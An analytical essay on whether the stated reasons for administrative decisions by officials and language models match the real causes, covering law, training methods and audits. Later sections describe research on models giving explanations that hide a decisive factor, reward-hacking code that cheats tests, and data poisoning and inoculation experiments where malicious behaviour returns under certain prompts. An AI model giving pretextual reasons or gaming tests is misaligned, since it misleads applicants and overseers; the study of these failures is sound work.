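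Their position is little help to an agency that wants a language model to write its justifications. They think people should write the justifications, because the facts in a model's training data cannot settle which values should prevail.

### The argument that someone must have reasoned

Pasquale and Malgieri reject the use of fine-tuned language models to supply reasons for a score. Their main objection is that the text would be composed to fit the outcome, so a citizen who relied on it would be arguing against grounds nobody had acted on. Language models also invent facts and can be biased, but the objection would remain even if developers solved both problems. Pasquale and Malgieri also fear that if a tool instantly drafts an argument for a judge's first view, she will lose the second thoughts that writing can prompt.

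One weak part of their case is the claim that a language model cannot apply law to facts because it only predicts the next word. How a model produces text does not settle whether its decision depends on the facts it cites, and leading models do well at identifying those facts when they have the rules, as Arunkumar V's tests of refusal explanations showed. The objection is much stronger where one program makes the decision and another writes the reasons, because the second program may have no access to the real grounds, however well it reasons.

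Pasquale later added an argument about the official's duty of active consideration, which Australian courts recognise and which he traces to *Tickner v Chapman*. The case concerned a development on land that a group of First Nations women held sacred. A statute required the minister to consider the submissions he received, but he relied on a summary. The judges held that he could have help finding out what the submissions contained but had to understand and weigh them himself. Justice Kiefel said that someone who reads only a summary is considering "someone else's view of them".

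The case concerned a particular Australian statute, so it binds neither the Home Office nor Nevada. Its reasoning still counts more heavily against the British summaries than one might expect, given that the tool producing them writes no reasons. A Home Office caseworker who decides from a summary may know the applicant's account only in the model's words, whereas a Nevada referee who held the hearing has at least heard the claimant.

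Pasquale recognises that a minister cannot read everything (the submissions in one later case ran to more than 700 pages), so he would require the minister to consider only the core arguments personally. He also rejects the comparison between a model and a law clerk who drafts for a judge, partly because a clerk can understand what a refusal would do to the person receiving it.

An official can actively consider an application and still give unfaithful reasons, for example by reading every page, refusing because of the applicant's country and citing the applicant's finances. Conversely, a model's draft might accurately state why the model recommended refusal even though no person thought about the case. The duty of active consideration instead protects the applicant's chance of persuading someone, which also matters.

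### Choosing the more convincing draft

In the administrative Turing test, a senior official chooses the draft that convinces him. A convincing explanation is by definition plausible, but the procedure does not check whether either draft states the grounds on which its author acted.

An unfaithful drafter has an advantage because he can choose whichever ground the file supports best, while a faithful drafter must give his real ground even if the file supports it poorly. Suppose an official chooses between a faithful and an unfaithful draft in each of 100 cases, and prefers the unfaithful one in 60. The agency then trains the next version of its model on 60 unfaithful explanations and 40 faithful ones, even though the official did his job properly every time.

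The senior official makes the decision, so one could reply that only the reasons that persuaded him count. This reply works when the two drafts recommend different outcomes. If one says the child's illness is serious enough, the other says it is not, and he sides with the better argument, that argument helped produce the decision. But when both drafts recommend refusal, the parent will lose whichever he picks, and he may only be choosing between two texts. In that case, the chosen reasons influenced the outcome no more than the rejected ones.

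The procedure still has advantages over Nevada's. Officials do not know which draft came from the model, so they cannot defer to it, and they always see an alternative. The agency can also count how often the model and the human drafter disagree. But it should treat the chosen drafts as evidence of what officials find convincing, not as examples of truthful explanation.

### Neurons and altered files

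Human officials do not have to describe their neurology when they give reasons, so agencies should not have to publish a model's inner workings. But it is still reasonable to ask whether the official would have refused the same applicant with a different passport. People often ask each other such questions and answer them without a brain scan.

Babic and colleagues overlook the question of motive in an example about a child who throws a rock at a window. They contrast a description of how he moved his arm with an account of why he thought it was acceptable. His parents might also want to know that he was angry with the neighbour. His anger is a motivating reason, and knowing about it helps them predict what he will do next time, even though it doesn't justify what he did.

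An agency can test whether a detail affected a model's decision by changing that detail in the file and rerunning the model. This requires access only to the model's inputs and outputs, not knowledge of the mathematics. The agency can't run the same test on an officer, who cannot forget the original file and decide it afresh. The comparison between models and human minds therefore fails on testability, which matters most for faithfulness.

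The law need not set a higher standard for machines. Danish law already requires explanations to be truthful, and German law requires an agency to state the main reasons that led to its decision. An agency could apply these requirements to officers and models alike, but check models more thoroughly because they are easier to check. A stricter duty for models alone carries some risk, since an agency could avoid it by leaving decisions to officers, whose biases are harder to measure.

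Rerunning the system is less informative when a person signs the result. Nevada could change a claimant's nationality in the input and see whether the draft ruling changes, but this would not show whether the referee would have signed the changed ruling.

To address this problem, Colorado's October draft rules on automated decisions presume that a tool materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the tool's recommendation and the decision matches it. Jackson Lewis' *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) notes that this applies even to a manager who also interviewed every candidate and read their files, although the employer may try to prove otherwise. Duane Morris' *Colorado’s Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the underlying law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that the rules would cover companies'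 tools for decisions about jobs, loans, public benefits and other matters.

National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026) reports that, under the August draft rules, an organisation does not comply if it cannot explain how the tool influenced the decision or cannot accurately explain the principal reasons for an adverse outcome. This is much closer to requiring the real reason for a decision than a good one.

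### Causes that a justification can hide

Babic and colleagues concede more than they suggest by making an exception for bribes. A bribe is an improper cause, so it discredits a judgment even if the written opinion is excellent. Nationality is also an improper cause where the law forbids officials to consider it. If evidence of such a cause can defeat a sound justification, an agency that can look for that evidence should do so.

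They also imagine an algorithm that ranks patients for organ transplants by fair and accepted criteria, except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding an algorithm can reduce trust in it. People would be right to lose trust in this one, and they could not have found the flaw by reading justifications, because a patient with a red sports car might have received an impeccable letter about his age and his chances of surviving surgery.

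Babic and colleagues could answer that a justification has to cover the overall pattern of decisions as well as the single case. In their example of a flu outbreak, doctors treat the sickest patients first and then find that they turn away Black patients four times as often as white ones. The white patients may be sicker, or the doctors may be failing to recognise illness in Black patients, and only the second explanation undermines the policy.

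This is a good answer, and it would catch the invented visa office. It also makes causes relevant again, because the doctors have to find out what produced the pattern to decide whether it is acceptable.

### When a sound justification is enough

A justification is enough, whatever actually caused the decision, when the facts it cites settle the outcome under the law and would settle it for anyone else. Danish agencies may tell an applicant only that she is too young or has not sent a doctor's certificate. If the rule has no exceptions and the agency applies it to everyone, her application would have failed whatever the official or the model was responding to, and she knows what to do next. Pasquale gives the example of a camera that records a driver running a red light.

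The agency must apply the rule to everyone in practice. In the hypothetical visa office, the officer approved half of the applicants with weak funds, so a refused applicant could fairly complain that the funds rule had not decided her case, even though she had failed to meet it.

The real reason for a decision matters more when the official has discretion. If a file supports approval as well as refusal, a justification for refusing cannot tell the applicant why the official chose to refuse. Zhou and Joachims' simulation suggested that such files may be common. Officials make discretionary judgements when they decide whether a visitor will leave on time or whether an illness is serious. Under European administrative law, officials with more discretion are already expected to give fuller reasons, but a longer explanation helps only if it includes the factor that decided the case.

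Favourable decisions need less explanation. Pasquale and Malgieri would let a scoring program award benefits without written reasons to a small number of people in urgent need whose claims closely resemble earlier successful ones. They would never let automation refuse a claim that had passed a low threshold of plausibility. They want to shorten serious delays. Of about a million people who applied for US disability insurance in one year, 36 per cent were approved initially and 59 per cent eventually, so more than 200,000 waited for benefits that the agency later granted.

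The proposal avoids unfaithful reasons by giving none, and it relies on regular audits to detect bias. The audits would have to include the claimants the program passed over. The program doesn't refuse these claimants, but if it selects claims partly because of how a particular group of doctors writes medical notes, other doctors' patients will wait longer without ever receiving a decision they could challenge. The proposal also suits benefits better than transplants, because moving one patient up a transplant queue moves another down.

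## Ways to obtain explanations that match the decision

An agency that wants truthful explanations can change how officers record decisions, what a model learns from, how developers train it, how the finished system works, and how auditors check the results. For human decisions, how the officer records the decision matters most, because nobody can later recover a reason the officer never wrote down.

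### Recording reasons as the officer decides

A case system could require officers to enter a finding on each legal criterion, with the evidence for it, before entering an outcome. Lerner and Tetlock's review gives some reason to expect this to improve decisions.

The visa officer who distrusts certain countries could still decide when he sees the passport and then fill in findings to match, but he would leave evidence. In the example with 1,000 files, he approved 250 people with weak funds. If the rules require enough money, he would have to record their funds as adequate and the same balances as inadequate for the people he refused. Anyone who sorted the findings by bank balance would see the inconsistency. This check works only if officers also record findings for approvals, which takes extra time on the cases that agencies now explain least.

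Officers' working notes might reveal more, because officers type them while still reading the file. Canada's immigration department deletes them daily, but an agency could keep them with the letter and record when the officer wrote each one.

An officer who expects the applicant to read his notes has the same reason to choose safe wording there as in the letter. Canada now sends the officer's final notes with most refusals, and lawyers complain that they contain canned lines. Disclosure may not be the cause, because the Chinook tool already suggested stock wording and applicants could already request their notes. A researcher could compare how much wording repeats in notes from before and after July 2025, when the department began sending them. If repetition rose while the software stayed the same, disclosure would be a likely cause.

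An agency could instead show officers' working notes only to auditors or a court. Officers might then write more freely, but applicants could not use the notes. An officer who knows that his ground for a decision is unlawful could also still leave it out of any document.

### Changing the training data

Developers can find boilerplate fairly easily. A program replaces names, dates and sums of money with placeholders and counts the number of decisions, n(s), that contain each sentence s. The developer then divides the training penalty for each sentence by that number:

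penalty for the reasons = −Σ (1/n(s)) log p(s | file, decision, earlier sentences)

When a sentence that appears in 1,000 letters has the same total weight in training as a sentence that appears once, training pushes the model much less toward reproducing stock paragraphs.

The count measures how often officers used a sentence, not whether it was true. Suppose 1,000 letters share a sentence about insufficient funds, which is false in 100 of them, and another 50 letters give individually worded reasons, 25 of them false. False reasons make up 12 per cent of the total. After the reweighting, the shared sentence counts as one letter and the other 50 keep their full weight. This removes almost all the repetition but raises the share of false reasons to 49 per cent. If the individually worded reasons had all been true, the share would have fallen to almost nothing. The result depends on who writes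 individually worded reasons and why, which the count does not measure.

Leaving out the reasons entirely wouldn't solve the problem either. The model that learned to lend by nationality never saw a misleading letter.

Another change is to put the analysis before the outcome. In *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025) went further by making both the decision and the explanation depend on the same analysis. One of their tasks was a fictional mortgage review, in which a fixed series of questions about income, age, debt and loan size determined the result. They trained five models to write the answers to these questions as a short code, such as "1,0,0,0,1". Each model then used that code to produce the decision and the explanation separately, with neither included in the input for the other.

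When the models skipped the code, the explanation ended with the same result as the decision in 82 to 88 per cent of cases. With the code, the two agreed every time. On a harder, abstract task, decisions and explanations agreed in at least 99.5 per cent of cases, but only 72 to 88 per cent of the decisions were right, so the explanations repeated the errors, as faithful explanations should. When Cahlik and colleagues altered one model's code by hand, almost all the alterations carried over into both the decision and the explanation, which is good evidence that both depended on the code.

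They could train the models this way because they had written the decision rules and knew the correct code for every application. An agency's old letters contain only the analysis the officer stated. If a model is trained to write that analysis before its decision, the applicant's country might still influence how it assesses her finances, as happened with the loan model. The decision and explanation would then agree, but neither would mention the country.

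Appeal decisions are a different kind of training material because reviewers sometimes state what the first officer did wrong. Afsharrad extracted nearly 9,000 such criticisms from 4,377 US immigration appeals. Some are about officers demanding evidence that the law does not require, and others are about officers ignoring evidence in the file. Afsharrad suggests using the criticisms to train models that detect similar errors, including in refusals written by AI.

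A detector of this kind could catch a letter that overlooks a pay slip. But the letters that reviewers don't criticise aren't necessarily truthful, because reviewers can overturn a refusal that gives the real reason and uphold one that doesn't. A developer who removed every overturned refusal from the training data could therefore end up with a larger share of unfaithful letters.

### Rewarding explanations that pass a test

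Instead of relying on officials' explanations, developers can test the model's own explanations. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* describes a way to do this with reinforcement learning. The researchers add a detail to a question and see whether the model's answer changes. They reward the model for mentioning the detail in its explanation if the answer changed, and for leaving it out if the answer stayed the same. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says he wants to be helpful. If adding the word "secretly" changes the model's answer to say that he wants to take credit, its explanation should mention the secrecy.

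The researchers trained two models with 8 billion weights and measured the correlation between the details that changed an answer and the details that the explanation mentioned. Training raised it from near zero to 0.54 and 0.40 for inserted words, and up to 0.66 for opinions such as "my teacher believes the answer is A". Some of the gain may be an artefact, because the researchers determined before training which details changed the answers and did not update this as the models changed.

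Models trained to answer yes or no when asked whether a detail had changed their decision became fairly good at it, but still left the detail out of their explanations. Training a model to imitate examples can work better when the examples are explanations, as they were for Doi and colleagues.

The improvement carried over to new sets of questions but hardly at all to new kinds of influence. One model trained on inserted words reached a correlation of only 0.18 when tested on stated opinions, and the other showed no such transfer. The explanations also became shorter, perhaps because a model that writes less is less likely to mention something irrelevant. A visa agency should therefore train its model on the influences it worries about, including nationality, and check that the letters still contain enough for an applicant to respond to.

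A model that passes may still make bad decisions. Hase and Potts, who use a similar reward, point out that it discourages a model from omitting a dubious cue from its explanation, but not from relying on that cue. Disclosure would still be progress in a visa office, because an applicant can successfully appeal a refusal if the letter gives an unlawful ground.

An agency might reward a model for explanations that pass a test that varies the applicant's nationality, and also for letters that lawyers rate as likely to survive review. The two rewards conflict whenever nationality drives a refusal. The model could earn both by no longer considering nationality, which would be the best result. It could also learn to react to something the test does not vary, such as the applicant's place of birth, and keep citing the applicant's finances.

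### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* is a way to train a model on flawed examples without teaching it to reproduce the flaws in general. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt, then leaves it out when people use the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) with programming solutions that cheated to pass a given test. During training, they told the model to write code that would work only on that test. When they removed the instruction, the model cheated less and solved more problems than one trained on the same solutions without it.

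Another of their experiments resembles the visa office more closely. They trained a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which every review that mentioned the ambiance had a high score and every other review a low one. A model trained normally learned this shortcut and did badly on new reviews where the pattern was reversed. When the training prompt stated that reviews about ambiance had higher scores, the model relied on the shortcut much less, and the best prompt restored most of the lost accuracy. A prompt about an irrelevant topic, such as shoe size, did much worse.

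Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, offer an explanation. Training changes a model more when the model was unlikely to produce the example. A prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour makes the official's false sentence more likely in advance, so the training penalty for that sentence is smaller and training changes the model's behaviour elsewhere less.

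Nobody appears to have tried this method on official reasons. A developer might put an instruction such as "give a ground that will survive an appeal, whether or not it is the real one" before each old refusal letter in the training data. The model would then learn the format and the law from the letters but, if the method worked, would not learn to explain decisions this way in general.

The developer has to know the unwanted behaviour in advance and describe it well, and small differences in wording can matter. In one experiment by Wichers and colleagues, an instruction to "behave as if" the user's answer was correct worked much better than one to "respond as if" it was. Most letters are probably true, so an instruction that calls every letter a pretext would misdescribe most of them.

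Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, studied a version of this last problem, in which most training examples show a wanted and an unwanted habit together, such as answering in French but in all capitals. They repeated the 5 per cent of examples that showed only the wanted habit until these made up a quarter of the training data. These examples kept ordinary prompts, and all the others got the inoculating instruction. In six settings, this suppressed the unwanted habit better than inoculating every example, and on average it preserved more of the wanted one. Mistakenly treating an example with the unwanted habit as clean did considerable damage, while mistakenly inoculating an example that showed only the wanted habit did little.

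An agency could therefore treat a letter as clean only when it is sure that the stated ground was the real one, for example when an applicant was refused because she sent no medical certificate and the rule allows no exceptions. Such letters differ from refusals that depend on judging whether a visitor will go home, so a model might learn to explain missing-certificate refusals truthfully but still give unfaithful explanations for all other decisions.

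The most serious problem is that the behaviour stays in the model and can return. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained models on bad advice about medicine, money and other subjects, with an instruction calling the assistant malicious and evil. Afterwards, the models gave malicious answers to unrelated questions 1.2 per cent of the time without the instruction and 48.1 per cent with it. Some of that increase may come from the models simply obeying the instruction, but less direct prompts, such as one about unusual tips, also raised the rate. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that even a prompt with the opposite meaning can bring the behaviour back if its form resembles that of the training prompt.

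Mixing bad examples with many good ones has the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no malicious answers to ordinary test questions, but when a user said he was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were malicious.

An agency that trains a model on refusal letters will use it to write refusal letters, so nearly every request will resemble the model's training. Inoculation is therefore more promising for stopping unfaithful explanation from spreading to other tasks than for making the letters themselves faithful.

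### Building the explanation from explicit rules

For some decisions, an agency can find the reasons without a model. It can write the eligibility rules as a program that makes each decision and lists the facts that determined it. Arunkumar V recommends this for eligibility decisions and wrote such programs for the US benefit rules in his tests.

A set of facts from a refused application is enough for refusal if the rules require refusal of every possible application that shares those facts. The program looks for the smallest such sets, and each one is a ground of refusal. For the family that applied for public housing, one set contains only the assets and the other only the home, so the letter should give both grounds.

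The program can attach a fixed paragraph to each ground for refusal. The paragraph is boilerplate, but it is true whenever the program uses it, because the same calculation produces the refusal and selects the paragraph. If the agency prefers to have a language model phrase the letter, it can give the model the complete list of grounds. When Arunkumar V did this with three small models, 95 per cent of their explanations were recourse-valid, meaning that changing the facts they cited could lead to approval. The program could check for remaining errors by comparing each letter with its own list before the agency sends it.

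An agency without such a program can still instruct a model to name every ground. Two open models that received this instruction and also reasoned at length reached 97 to 98 per cent, but only 84 to 90 per cent when there were four or more grounds. The instruction also led most of the small models to cite more facts that were irrelevant to the refusal.

Sometimes no change by the applicant would reverse a refusal. Under the public housing rules, 86 per cent of the possible refusals with several grounds include one that the applicant cannot change and that is enough for refusal by itself. This figure is based on combinations of facts, not real families, so the share among actual applicants may be quite different. A letter to an applicant in this position should tell her that no change would help, not suggest that she reduce her savings.

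A program can also follow the wrong rules faithfully. Arunkumar V's versions simplify the regulations, and the published regulations did not reflect recent changes in the statutes. Someone also has to supply the facts, and may misrecord them. If a caseworker who dislikes an applicant records her derelict cottage as a "suitable" home, the program will refuse her and correctly give the home as the reason, but its explanation will not mention the caseworker's dislike.

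Discretionary decisions consist almost entirely of that step. A program can check whether a visitor has £3,000, but not whether she will go home when her visa expires. If an agency wrote the rule as "refuse if the officer is not satisfied that she will leave", the program would explain every refusal by reporting that the officer was not satisfied. A fuller explanation would require a rule for weighing her job, her family and her earlier trips, which would replace the officer's discretion with a formula.

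Requiring officers to list every ground can make explanations of discretionary decisions worse. Under fixed rules, each listed ground would have been enough for refusal by itself. But an officer with discretion may list every weakness he can find in the file, including some that didn't affect his decision. The applicant then can't tell which weakness mattered, and the decision is harder to overturn because a court can reject one ground and uphold the refusal on another, as happened to Abigail Ocran.

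### Comparing many decisions

For discretionary decisions, an agency has to look for unstated influences across many cases. If it uses a model, it can test for them with pairs of files that differ in one feature, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. Their method can find influences that nobody suspected. In a hiring test, they found that the model QwQ-32B accepted candidates 4 percentage points more often when their applications showed greater proficiency in Spanish, without giving this as a reason. An agency could repeat such a test whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the past cases the system retrieves.

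An agency cannot have an officer decide the same case afresh, but it can give some files to a second officer who does not know the first decision, or assign files at random and compare officers' refusal rates, as researchers have in effect done with asylum judges. It should also check whether each ground stated for a refusal applied to people it approved. To do that, it would need to keep structured records on every applicant, including nationality and other sensitive details that it might prefer to delete for privacy.

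Auditors should measure outcomes directly rather than infer them from the quality of explanations. El Kacemi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on European human rights cases with an extra penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. The gap between its predictions for different demographic groups did not shrink. But in all five training runs, the words that an explanation method picked out as important became worse at reproducing the model's predictions by themselves. The study tested highlighted words, not written reasons, but it shows that explanations can become less faithful while fairness stays the same.

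An audit of many cases also cannot show whether an individual applicant's letter is true. Suppose it finds that officers refused 40 per cent of applicants from one country and 36 per cent of comparable applicants from elsewhere. Among 1,000 applicants from that country, officers refused about 40 extra people, but the 400 refusal letters don't show which ones. The agency could have other officers decide all 400 cases again with the nationality hidden, as long as the rest of the file doesn't reveal it.
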